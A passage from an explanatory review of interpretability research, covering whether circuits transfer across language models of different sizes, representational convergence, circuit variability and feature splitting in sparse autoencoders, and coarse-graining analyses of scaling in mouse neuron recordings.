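4. Adjust W to bring the output closer to the larger model's normal output. A penalty on the average m stops W from simply keeping every component.

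Training W doesn't require a known circuit in the larger model. To test a predicted circuit, Shao and colleagues kept different proportions of the highest-scoring components and measured faithfulness at each proportion. The score is the area under the faithfulness curve, and an untrained W scores about 0.25. The table compares circuits found directly in the 3-billion-parameter Llama with circuits transferred from the smaller one. For each task, W was trained only on the other five.

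| Task | Found directly | Transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Multiple-choice questions about colours | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Addition | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Subtraction | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| Science questions, easy | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Science questions, hard | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.44 |

The transferred circuits were better on average, but only because the direct method failed on arithmetic, where it did no better than an untrained W. On the other four tasks, transferred circuits averaged 0.41 and direct ones 0.44. Transfer used information from the small model, since shuffling that model's scores lowered the transferred circuits' overall average from 0.44 to about 0.30.

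Shao and colleagues also trained W on one task at a time and tested it on all six. W often scored well on tasks it had not been trained on, and training on the test task did not always give the best result. Scores on the multiple-choice and science questions were high after training on any of several tasks. Shao and colleagues conclude that W learns a partly reusable correspondence between the two models. W may instead learn to favour components of the larger model that every task needs. Giving W the small model's circuit for the wrong task would help to distinguish these explanations, because the score should fall sharply only if the correspondence is specific.

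Transfer worked much worse for most other pairs of models. The next table gives the best transferred result for the multiple-choice task. Scores can exceed 1 because a circuit can outperform the full model. The published recovery rate divides the transferred score by the direct score, which counts the roughly 0.25 that an untrained W already achieves as recovery. The last column subtracts that baseline from both scores before dividing.

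| Models (billions of parameters) | Transferred | Found directly | Published recovery | Recovery above baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 to 3 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 103% | 105% |
| Llama, 1 to 8 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| Llama, 3 to 8 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 45% | 27% |
| Qwen, 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 28% | 6% |
| Qwen, 0.5 to 3 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 33% | 14% |
| Qwen, 1.5 to 3 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 29% | 6% |

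The Llama models are also not fully independent. Meta made the two smaller ones by pruning an 8-billion-parameter Llama and training the pruned models to imitate larger ones. Some of the similarity between their circuits may therefore come from this shared origin.

However, poor transfer is weak evidence that circuits differ. On indirect object identification in GPT-2, circuits found directly in the larger models scored 1.30 to 1.42, while transferred ones scored 0.22 to 0.30. Yet Merullo and colleagues had found much the same circuit for this task in GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium, so the transfer probably failed more because of the method than because of the models. A more flexible map did not solve the problem in Llama. It raised the average from 0.38 to 0.50 when Shao and colleagues trained and tested on the same task, but lowered it from 0.44 to 0.32 on unfamiliar tasks.

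### What, where and how in two code models

Wilam compared two models trained by different companies, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B. Because models may agree in one respect and differ in another, Wilam asked three separate questions: what gets its own circuitry, where in the model it sits, and how it builds up from layer to layer.

For each of 58 Python and 57 Rust constructs, Wilam found the MLP neurons that were active on every prompt containing the construct, then excluded those that were also active when the keyword appeared in another role, such as the word "for" in a comment. The proportion left, called the concept fraction, measures how much of the circuitry is specific to the construct rather than to the word.

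Qwen and DeepSeek had specific circuitry for largely the same constructs. Their rankings of the constructs by concept fraction had a correlation of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. The location of this circuitry differed, with the concept fraction peaking at layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen but at layers 6 and 7 of 32 in DeepSeek. Each model used similar layers for both languages, so the difference seems to come from the models.

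The evidence on how circuits build up across layers is more mixed. For six Python constructs, including `import` and `break`, Qwen's circuits grew sharply at layers 2 and 3, while DeepSeek's stayed nearly empty until layers 10 to 12 and then grew steadily. But when Wilam classified every construct by the shape of its circuit's growth, the class was the same in both models for 89% of the Python constructs and 85% of the Rust ones.

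Wilam concludes that the content of representations is universal but their organisation is not. However, Wilam also says that the concept fraction depends heavily on how ambiguous a keyword is. The two models may therefore agree on content, ranking the constructs alike, simply because some keywords are more ambiguous than others in any collection of code. The ranking also does not show whether the neurons do the same computation in both models.

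Causal evidence comes only from Qwen on Python. Removing the neurons specific to a construct had a clear and selective effect for `import`, `try`, `while` and `assert`. The effect was marginal for `for` and function definitions, and for `break` it was smaller than that of removing random neurons. Wilam compared only two models, so can't say whether a third would follow the same pattern, and proposes testing one next.

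### Whether representations converge as models grow

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that models converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable. They applied it even to pairs of models where one was trained on images and the other on text. Such convergence would be a form of similarity that increases with scale, but it wouldn't prove that the models share circuits, because two models could compute the same representation in different ways.

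The main measure in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" used 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture, it compared the ten other pictures that an image model represented most similarly with the ten other captions that a language model represented as closest to the picture's own caption. The score was the proportion of neighbours that the two lists shared, which would be about 0.01 for unrelated models. More capable language models shared more neighbours with image models.

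Other measures of similarity can rise with model size for purely statistical reasons, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed. Unrelated representations look more similar on measures of global geometry when a model has more dimensions. Deeper models also provide more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report only the best pair. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions many times and repeated the whole search over layers after each shuffle. If c is the score that about 5% of the shuffles exceed, then:

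calibrated score = (observed score − c) / (1 − c), or 0 if this is negative

After calibration, the correlation between linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), a global measure, and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on their distances or overall arrangement. A correlation of 0.45 is not negligible, so their data weaken the case for global convergence without ruling it out.

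*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev et al., 2026) found that even the agreement on neighbours was coarse. When the collection grew from 1,024 pairs to 15 million, the overlap between the models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small collection, any picture of a car may be among the nearest to another car, but in a large one, an image model can find a car in the same pose while a language model finds a caption about the same make. The overlap remained stable when the comparison always used the nearest 1% of the collection, so the models did agree on broad categories.

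The original trend did not continue in newer language models when capability was measured with four tests of reasoning and knowledge. Agreement with image models levelled off, and the old trend line predicted the newer results less accurately than their own average did. The trend partly continued when capability was measured with two older tests of next-word prediction and common sense.

These failures concern models trained on different kinds of data. In the large collections, pairs of image models and pairs of text models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62. The results therefore weaken the case for convergence between image and text models, but not necessarily the case for similar circuits in two language models.

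*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes the conclusion that only local structure converges. Earlier work compared a local measure that ignored distances with global measures that used them. To separate the two factors, the paper builds a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, it finds the shortest set of links that connects all the items, called a minimum spanning tree, and then counts the links that both models' trees contain. After calibration, this overlap generally rose with capability, as the overlap between neighbours did.

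The measure is less global than it sounds. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links are local.

You and colleagues then gave each shared link a weight according to how well the two models agreed on its length. If the lengths are d₁ and d₂, the weight is

e^(−|ln d₁ − ln d₂| / τ)

where a smaller τ is stricter. Convergence weakened as they lowered τ from 1 to 0.01 and then to 0.0001. But a difference of 10% in length, which gives a weight of 0.91 at τ = 1, gives only 0.00007 at τ = 0.01. At the stricter settings, models would fail the test even if their distances agreed fairly well.

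### Recurrence and scale invariance

A circuit is scale-invariant only if it recurs in small and large models and its size, depth or redundancy changes with model size according to a stated rule. For example, the number of attention heads needed to reach a fixed level of faithfulness might grow as a power of the number of parameters. If a circuit needed 20 heads in a model with 100 million parameters and 40 in one with a billion, the exponent would be about 0.30. The rule would then predict 80 heads at 10 billion parameters, and researchers could check whether other tasks and model families had the same exponent.

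None of the circuit comparisons above measured such an exponent. Tigges and colleagues found that larger models tended to have larger circuits, but a circuit's size could also change considerably during training while its algorithm stayed the same. A single measurement per model would therefore be unreliable. The limited range of model sizes is another obstacle. Shao and colleagues note that most circuit searches involve models of about 8 billion parameters or fewer, with rare exceptions such as a 2023 study of the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla.

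*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* identifies a core of edges that belong to a Pythia model's circuit under each of five input conditions. In the 70-million-parameter model, 82% of these edges appeared in all three independent runs of ACDC. The proportion was 71% at 160 million parameters and 60% at 410 million. Larger models may be more redundant, with more interchangeable parts, or ACDC may be less reliable on them. The paper also covers two larger Pythia models, but acknowledges that five models are too few to distinguish between the possible causes.

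The evidence is mixed for the simplest rule about depth, that a circuit stays at the same relative depth across models. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern for features. Those in a given layer of Pythia usually had their best match at about twice that layer number in Mamba, which has twice as many layers. But in Wilam's two models, the most specific circuitry was at about two-thirds of the depth in one and one-fifth in the other. Shao and colleagues found that mapping each layer to the layers at the same relative depth in a larger model did no better than an untrained W on any task.

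*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) finds that loss in language models falls in inverse proportion to depth, probably because many layers do similar work and average out each other's errors. Averaging n independent errors of equal size divides the expected squared error by n, so doubling the number of layers would halve this part of the loss. Like the collapse of loss curves, this scaling rule describes the whole model's performance, not any particular circuit. But if the explanation is right, the number of heads that do the same job might also grow in proportion to depth. Researchers could test this by counting the mover heads for indirect object identification in models that differ only in depth.

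## The same circuit examined at different resolutions

Researchers usually compare two circuits using a single unit of description, and the choice of unit can determine whether the circuits look the same. Li and Subramani found that circuits made of whole components looked general, while circuits made of neurons looked task-specific. Networks that learn modular addition also look alike or different depending on how abstractly researchers describe their algorithm. One way to check a finding that two circuits are the same is to repeat the comparison at other resolutions. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, by Alireza Bayat Makou and colleagues, is the most thorough attempt to do this in language models.

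### Seventy-five circuits for one task

Bayat Makou and colleagues chose a task that should need only one mechanism. The prompt contains five random words, a sixth word, ten more random words, and then the first five again, and the model has to produce the sixth. An induction head can do this with any words, so rare words should not need a different circuit from common ones.

The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the training text of the Pythia models. Within a band, the most common words were about 3.5 times as frequent as the rarest. Each band had 703 lowercase words, with the same mix of word lengths. A fifth, control condition drew from all four bands in proportion to frequency. The researchers ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, with newly sampled words each time. This produced 75 circuits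 (5 conditions × 5 models × 3 runs).

The table shows how much the circuits overlapped. The chance column applies the earlier formula, p / (2 − p), to each model's average circuit size.

| Parameters | Edges kept | Overlap by chance | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 30.9% | 0.18 | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| 160 million | 12.3% | 0.07 | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| 410 million | 4.4% | 0.02 | 0.446 | 0.430 |
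| 1 billion | 9.1% | 0.05 | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| 1.4 billion | 2.8% | 0.01 | 0.385 | 0.366 |

Circuits from different bands were slightly less alike than circuits from the same band, and the difference was statistically reliable in every model. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were also larger. In the largest model, a circuit for rare words and one for common words shared little more than a third of their edges, but two runs of ACDC on the same band differed almost as much. A researcher who ran ACDC only once on each band would not see the variation within bands, and might well conclude that the model has two mechanisms.

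### Whether the different edges do different work

Circuits lost little accuracy on average when used on other bands. In the largest model, they scored 88% on their own band and 86% on the others. However, circuits from the more common bands transferred less well to the rarer ones. They scored only 71.7% there, while circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common bands. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits.

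They then sorted the edges by how many of the five conditions used them. Edges found in all five form the universal core, and edges found in only one are called band-specific. In the largest model, adding band-specific edges to the universal core raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the edges' own band and 73.3 on the other bands, so 97% of the benefit carried over. That share was 81% in the smallest model and between 93% and 96% in the rest.

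This test may be less demanding than it sounds. In all five models, the gain on the edges' own band equals the difference between the universal core and the full circuit. But Bayat Makou and colleagues also report that edges found in only one condition add almost nothing. They most likely added every edge of a band's circuit outside the universal core, including edges shared by two, three or four conditions. If so, the test mostly repeats the finding that whole circuits transfer.

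The edges shared by at least three of the five conditions provide a better argument against specialisation. In the models above 70 million parameters, this majority core closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the universal core and the full circuit. The edges used by only one or two conditions were therefore nearly dispensable. They were also unstable, since about 90% of the edges specific to one band appeared in only one of its three runs.

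In the largest model, the majority cores of different bands had an overlap of 0.656, compared with 0.366 for the full circuits. Discarding the least-shared edges is bound to raise the overlap, which explains some of this increase. More importantly, discarding them reduced accuracy only slightly.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also swapped the activity at the final position between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted activity at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same band. These figures are for the layer where swapping worked best, layer 21 of 24 in the largest model. By then the activity may already contain the chosen word, however the model found it. The swaps are therefore good evidence that the answer has the same format across bands, but weaker evidence that the model finds it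 in the same way.

Circuits still had a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points on their own band. The researchers attribute it to their use of corrupted activity for the deleted edges, because it disappeared when they used zeros. But with zeros, the added edges improved accuracy by less than half a point in the three largest models, which left hardly any advantage to detect. With average activity, the 1-billion-parameter model had an advantage of about 7 points, though this was not statistically significant. A little real specialisation is therefore still possible.

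The one clear difference between the bands was how late the models settled on a word. When the researchers decoded a prediction from each layer in turn, the models settled on rare words after 78 to 90% of their layers and on common words after 61 to 72%. The extracted circuits showed the same delay.

### Keeping an edge or keeping a component

To test a circuit made of edges, researchers have to decide what activity the other edges of the same components will carry. Suppose an attention head sends its output to 40 later components, and ACDC has kept only one of those edges. In edge-level evaluation, that edge carries activity from the original prompt and the other 39 carry corrupted activity. In source-level evaluation, all 40 edges carry the original activity, including the 39 that ACDC removed, because the head is the source of at least one edge in the circuit.

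The universal core's score depended heavily on whether it was evaluated at edge level or source level. In the largest model, the core scored about 12% at edge level and about 97% at source level, an increase of 85 points. In the smallest model, the increase was 22 points. Researchers who used only one level could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the universal core is nearly sufficient for the task.

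The 85 points are not an estimate of the typical error in published circuits, because the universal core is deliberately incomplete. The full circuits of the largest model scored 88% at edge level, so restoring the deleted connections could raise their score by at most 12 points.

Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend edge-level evaluation as the main measure, which is right for claims about connections. Source-level evaluation is a fair test of a claim that certain heads matter, but its result is not evidence about how those heads are connected. For example, Merullo and colleagues' comparison of two tasks counted whole heads, so it does not show whether the tasks connect those heads in the same way.

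### A control with two mechanisms

Finding no specialisation is weak evidence of its absence if the tests could not have detected it, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of the prompt indicates which rule to use. Under one rule, the model must find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what followed it. Under the other, it must ignore the earlier text and answer from a table it memorised in training.

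Seven of the ten models learned both rules. In six of them, ablating the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not the memorised table, and ablating the MLPs in the same layers did the reverse. Because these six models clearly used different parts for the two rules, the researchers ran their full procedure on them. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly between runs. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

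This shows that the procedure can detect a large difference between mechanisms. It is weaker evidence that the procedure can detect small differences, because copying with attention heads and using MLPs as a lookup table are about as different as two mechanisms in a transformer can be.

### A second task, and what the tests could miss

The researchers repeated the main comparisons on subject–verb agreement, where the model had to choose between "is" and "are" when a noun of the opposite number came between the subject and the verb. They could match word lengths in only three of the bands. Between 94 and 99% of the benefit of band-specific edges carried over to other bands, and the majority core again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. One of the five models had a statistically significant advantage of 1.9 points on a circuit's own band.

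Circuits for rare words were not consistently larger on this task, and in four of the five models they transferred worse than the other circuits. This supports the explanation that circuit size caused the lopsided transfer in the copying task. The researchers did not repeat the activity swaps or the source-level evaluation.

They also state three limits on the negative result for copying:

- ACDC kept or deleted each edge for the whole text at once. If rare words used an edge at one position and common words used it at another, the two circuits would look identical.
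- The circuits consist of connections between whole components, so the tests could not show whether a component used different features for different bands.
- Depending on the model, the transfer test had an 80% chance of detecting an own-band advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 points. It could have missed a much smaller one.

The second limit is practical. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites a 2026 study by Franco and colleagues, who found that a head in the circuit for indirect object identification could carry different internal signals for differently worded prompts while keeping the same general role. In that case the circuits look the same at the level of heads and differ only at a finer resolution.

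### Several valid explanations of one network

A more basic difficulty is that one network may have many circuits that pass every test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) showed this with networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which outputs 1 only when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

The researchers first tested every possible subnetwork and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. For each of these circuits, they then looked for ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that matched their activity. Each circuit had an average of about 536 such interpretations, for a total of roughly 45,500.

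They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm, so the same network passed a strict causal test for two different algorithms.

When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. Many of the explanations may differ only trivially, but Méloux and colleagues found that selecting for sparsity still left more than one. They acknowledge that large language models might behave differently, but argue that anyone who believes so should show why.

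GPT-2 seems to have the same problem. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used gradient descent to find a set of edges that could do indirect object identification with all other edges set to zero. It then searched for a second set, with a penalty for reusing edges from the first. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and both reached 100% accuracy, but they shared only 96 edges, about 4% of their union.

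It is less clear that GPT-2 normally uses both sets of edges. Gradient descent selected these edges because they could do the task, and strong lottery tickets show that a well-chosen mask can produce a working subnetwork without training its weights. When Chen and colleagues removed either set from the full model, accuracy fell to about 46%, even though over 90% of the other set remained. Either the 96 shared edges are crucial, or each set works well only when the rest of the model is removed. Neither possibility fits well with the model using two independent routes in parallel.

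Researchers can also get different circuits unintentionally. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) varied the prompt sample, prompt wording and search settings in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. Even small changes often produced very different circuits.

Some of this variation reflects real differences in how the model processes prompts. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, used a better scoring method to reduce the variation between samples of prompts, but concluded that rephrasing changes the circuit because prompts with different templates tend to activate different circuits in the model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* points out that the usual workflow cannot reveal that a task involves several mechanisms, because it averages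 the scores over all prompts and returns one circuit.

### Features that split

Researchers who use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also have to choose a dictionary size. A small dictionary may have one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. In a larger one, this feature may split into three, for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. If splitting stopped at some size, the features at that size might be the natural units for circuits.

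Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, define canonical units as unique, complete (with nothing missing) and atomic (indivisible). The researchers tested completeness and atomicity, mostly with eight SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small. The dictionary size doubled at each step, from 768 features to 98,304.

Moving features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one tests whether the smaller one is complete. A feature that reduces the smaller dictionary's error carries information it had missed, while one that increases the error mostly duplicates something already there. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Features without a close match tended to reduce the error, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete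 rather than just a coarser grouping of the same features.

Leask and colleagues tested whether features were atomic by training a second SAE on the features of a dictionary with 49,152 entries. The second SAE broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital E. A language model shown only the parts picked out the original feature from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. But the parts explained only 55% of the variation among the original features.

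Larger dictionaries can also combine features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features needs two of them, blue and square, to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine features can have one for every combination, so it needs only one at a time. SAE training rewards using few features at once, so it favours the nine combinations even though they contain no new information.

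Hierarchies of concepts cause a related problem. According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), SAEs recover features reliably when switching one off leaves the possible values of the others unchanged. A concept and its subtypes violate this condition, because switching off "animal" also rules out "dog". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes one common result, called absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some of the inputs it should cover because a more specific feature activates instead.

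Feature splitting can make a circuit seem to change when the network has not. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) explains that when one feature is split into several, each gets a lower score. Suppose a researcher keeps every feature that accounts for at least 10% of a behaviour. A feature that accounts for 12% is included in the circuit, but if a larger dictionary splits it into three features that account for 4% each, all three are left out.

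Dictionaries are not completely arbitrary, however. In transformers trained on molecules, *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) found that larger dictionaries closely reproduced over 80% of a smaller one's features in early layers and 55 to 65% in other layers. In a toy task with a known number of meaningful features, *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) found that the number of features levelled off as the dictionary grew if the training penalty for using many features was strong enough, but kept rising if the penalty was weak.

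Agreement between random seeds also depends on the sparsity setting of the sparse autoencoder (SAE). *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable across seeds at a setting of 64, about 56% at 128, and almost none at 256. A researcher could therefore find either strong or weak evidence for universal features in the same model by changing this setting.

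### When coarse units make circuits look alike

Coarse units can produce agreement by chance. Suppose two circuits each contain a random 3% of a network's edges, about the proportion in the largest Pythia model above. We sort the edges into groups of b and count a group as part of a circuit if the circuit contains at least one of its edges. The proportion of groups in each circuit is then 1 − 0.97^b, and we put this into the formula for chance overlap to get the last column.

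| Edges per group | Groups in each circuit | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.02 |
| 10 | 26% | 0.15 |
| 50 | 78% | 0.64 |
| 100 | 95% | 0.91 |

These circuits have nothing in common, but they look nearly identical at the coarsest resolution. Real circuits tend to concentrate their edges in fewer components, which weakens this apparent similarity, but each resolution still needs its own baseline for how much similarity to expect by chance.

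If two circuits overlapped far more than chance at every group size, the conclusion that they are similar would be robust. Scale invariance is a stronger property because it requires that applying the same coarse-graining map repeatedly gives a regular result. Going from edges to components is only one coarse-graining step, and source-level evaluation is only a more lenient test of the same circuit.

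Doubling the size of a dictionary is a step that researchers can repeat. In Leask and colleagues' eight dictionaries, the first doubling reduced the reconstruction error by 18%, from 2.72 to 2.22, but the last reduced it by only 6%, from 1.21 to 1.14. Under a single power law, every doubling would reduce the error by the same percentage. A power law that levels off at some minimum error might fit, but eight dictionaries for one layer of one model are too few to test this properly.

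Even if the fit were perfect, comparing dictionaries of different sizes would differ from using the renormalization group, in which physicists calculate the coarse description from the fine one. Researchers train each dictionary separately, and merging the features of a large dictionary does not generally produce the smaller one, because features combine as well as split.

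## Brain recordings: scaling measured by coarse-graining neurons

Neuroscientists already have a repeatable coarse-graining step for neurons, which calculates each coarser description directly from the finer one. Researchers have applied it at least eight times in a row to a recording of more than a thousand neurons in a mouse. The results look much like those of a system at a critical point, but researchers disagree about the cause. Similar results in an artificial network would be open to the same disagreement.

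### The critical brain hypothesis

According to the critical brain hypothesis, networks of neurons operate close to a phase transition, such as the boundary between activity that dies out and activity that sustains itself. Near such a boundary, a small input can trigger responses of almost any size, so supporters of the hypothesis expect a critical brain to be sensitive to weak signals and good at transmitting information. Early evidence came from neuronal avalanches, whose sizes and durations follow power laws. But Nicoletti, Suweis and Maritan (2020), in *Testing the critical brain hypothesis using a phenomelogical renormalization group*, point out that non-critical processes may produce the same exponents. It is also unclear which transition the brain would be near. Morales, Di Santo and Muñoz (2021), in *Quasi-universal scaling in mouse-brain neuronal activity stems from edge-of-instability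 critical dynamics*, list three candidates: the spread of activity, the onset of synchrony among neurons, and the edge of instability, where small disturbances stop dying away.

### Pairing neurons by correlation

Meshulam, Gauthier and colleagues (2018), in *Coarse-graining, fixed points, and scaling in a large population of neurons*, introduced the coarse-graining procedure. They analysed 1,485 neurons in the hippocampus of a mouse running along a virtual track. In a magnet, each block consists of neighbouring arrows. A neuron, however, can connect to others right across the recorded area, so distance is a poor guide to which neurons belong together. Meshulam and colleagues used correlation instead:

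1. Find the two neurons whose activity is most strongly correlated, and pair them.
2. Set that pair aside and find the most correlated pair among the rest, until every neuron has a partner.
3. Add the activity of the two neurons in each pair to get one coarser variable.
4. Recalculate the correlations and repeat, which gives clusters of 4, 8, 16 neurons and so on.

Researchers call this a phenomenological renormalization group (RG) because it starts from data and needs no model of the interactions between neurons. It can therefore show how the statistics of the clusters change, but not how those interactions change.

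One such statistic is the variance of a cluster's total activity. If each of the K neurons in a cluster has variance v, and the average correlation between two of them is c, the variance of the total is

vK + vK(K − 1)c

The variance grows as K^1 for independent neurons (c = 0) and as K^2 for fully correlated neurons (c = 1). If c is fixed between 0 and 1, the second term dominates in large clusters and the growth approaches K^2. For a steady intermediate power such as K^1.4, c has to fall in a regular way as the clusters grow, from 0.32 in pairs to about 0.03 in clusters of 256.

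Meshulam's team found almost exactly that power. Their longer paper, *Coarse-graining and hints of scaling in a population of 1000+ neurons* (Meshulam, Gauthier and colleagues, 2018), reports an exponent of 1.4 ± 0.06 over a hundredfold range of cluster sizes. Each doubling of cluster size multiplied the variance by about 2.6, compared with 2 for independent neurons and 4 for fully correlated ones.

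Three other quantities also followed power laws:

- The logarithm of the probability that a whole cluster is silent grew in size as K^0.88. For independent neurons the power would be 1.
- The correlation time, roughly how long a cluster's activity stays similar to itself, grew as K^0.16.
- The eigenvalues of a cluster's covariance matrix, which measure how much its separate patterns of activity vary, fell as the 0.71 power of their rank.

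The distribution of cluster activity settled into a shape close to an exponential, whereas the distribution in the earlier example of summed coins approached a Gaussian. A second version of the procedure, which keeps only the strongest patterns of activity across all the neurons, also produced a non-Gaussian distribution.

Meshulam and colleagues repeated the experiment in two more mice. The exponent for silence was nearly the same in all three (0.88, 0.89 and 0.86), but the exponent for variance differed (1.40, 1.56 and 1.73) by about twice as much as measurement error would explain. Many hippocampal neurons are place cells, which fire only when the animal is in a particular place, so the team also checked whether the mouse's movement alone could produce the scaling. Simulated neurons that fired independently of one another, with the same probability at each place as the real neurons, did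 not show the scaling.

### Sixteen regions of the mouse brain

Morales and colleagues applied the procedure to electrode recordings from 16 regions of the mouse brain, each with at least 128 neurons recorded at once. While the mice rested, the variance followed a power law in every region, with an average exponent of 1.38 ± 0.08. The average exponents for silence, correlation time and eigenvalues were 0.79, 0.21 and 0.84. None of the four changed significantly when the mice performed a task.

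They call this scaling quasi-universal, acknowledging that the exponents agree less closely than in physics. The agreement between variance exponents is also limited evidence, because they could hardly fall outside the range from 1 to 2. But the brain regions differ considerably in anatomy and function, so even rough agreement needs an explanation.

The scaling disappeared when the researchers shuffled the spikes (the neurons' electrical pulses) in time or between neurons, or shifted each neuron's record by a random amount, so it depends on real correlations between neurons. These controls do not show where the correlations come from, because shuffling removes correlations caused by shared input as well as those caused by connections between neurons.

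Morales and colleagues also analysed recordings from the visual cortex of mice that saw the same images twice. They separated the activity that recurred with an image from the remaining background activity. The background had nearly the same variance exponent as the total activity, while the image-related part had a clearly different one. The eigenvalue exponent of the image-related part depended on how complex the images were. So the exponents shared across regions seem to belong mostly to background activity rather than to image processing.

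### Scaling from hidden shared inputs

The main objection to reading these results as criticality comes from Morrell, Sederberg and Nemenman (2020), in *Latent dynamical variables produce signatures of spatiotemporal criticality in large biological systems*. They simulated 1,024 neurons with no connections between them, so the neurons could not have a collective phase transition. All the neurons received the same ten hidden inputs, which were slowly drifting random signals that might represent something like the animal's alertness. Each neuron responded to its own random mixture of the ten. Half were also place cells, but the scaling in the simulation did not depend on this.

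The procedure gave a variance exponent of 1.37 ± 0.01, well within the error of the first mouse's 1.4. It also produced the other power laws and the non-Gaussian distribution, probably because neurons with similar mixtures pair up first and later steps combine less similar ones, so the average correlation falls gradually as the clusters grow.

The match was not perfect. Morrell and colleagues describe their exponent for silence, 0.84 ± 0.01, as within the experimental error, but the first mouse's value was 0.88 ± 0.01. The scaling also appeared only when there were at least five hidden inputs, at least half of the neurons responded to them, and the neurons were silent most of the time. The strength of the inputs had to be between 0.9 and 1.2, out of a tested range of 0.8 to 1.5. These requirements are fairly loose, though, and none of them puts the neurons at a critical point.

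### Testing the procedure on known models

Nicoletti and colleagues tested the procedure on models with known critical points. Their main model was the contact process, in which active sites on a grid switch off at a fixed rate and switch on their neighbours at an adjustable rate. If the adjustable rate is too low, all activity eventually stops for good.

At the critical point, the procedure gave an eigenvalue exponent of 0.63 ± 0.02, where theory predicts about 0.6. For a two-dimensional Ising magnet it gave 0.88 ± 0.03, and the exact value is 7/8 (0.875). The procedure can therefore recover a critical exponent. The results also show that the mouse hippocampus does not simply behave like the contact process on a grid, whose exponents were 0.65 for silence and 0.50 for correlation time.

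Nicoletti and colleagues then raised the spreading rate to 10% above the critical value. The variance and the probability of silence still followed power laws, much as at the critical point, but the eigenvalues no longer did, and the second version of the procedure now produced a Gaussian distribution. The variance alone would therefore have wrongly suggested that the system was critical.

In another test, unconnected neurons shared a single firing probability, redrawn at every moment from between 0 and 1. The second version of the procedure failed, giving a non-Gaussian distribution although nothing was critical. Pairing the neurons did reveal the difference, because every two neurons have the same correlation of 1/3 and the variance doesn't follow a power law. From the formula above, going from one neuron to two multiplies the variance by 2.67, almost exactly as K^1.4 would, but going from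 128 to 256 multiplies it by 3.97. Telling this case apart from a power law therefore requires a wide range of cluster sizes.

Nicoletti and colleagues conclude that these signs are necessary but not sufficient for criticality. They recommend using both versions of the procedure and all the measured quantities together. Doing so would have identified both of their own false positives, but Morrell and colleagues' neurons passed both versions.

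### The replies

A later review, *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024), rejects the idea that scaling arises generically from hidden inputs. It maintains that coarse-graining can identify critical points unambiguously if researchers check the full range of behaviours. The objection to generic scaling is fair, since many settings that Morrell and colleagues tested do not produce scaling. However, a single non-critical model with similar exponents is enough to show that scaling alone does not establish criticality.

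Morales and colleagues looked for independent evidence that the brain is near the edge of instability. They used a formula for λ, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of connections between neurons, which equals 1 at the edge:

λ = √(1 − √(1/(1 + NΔ²)))

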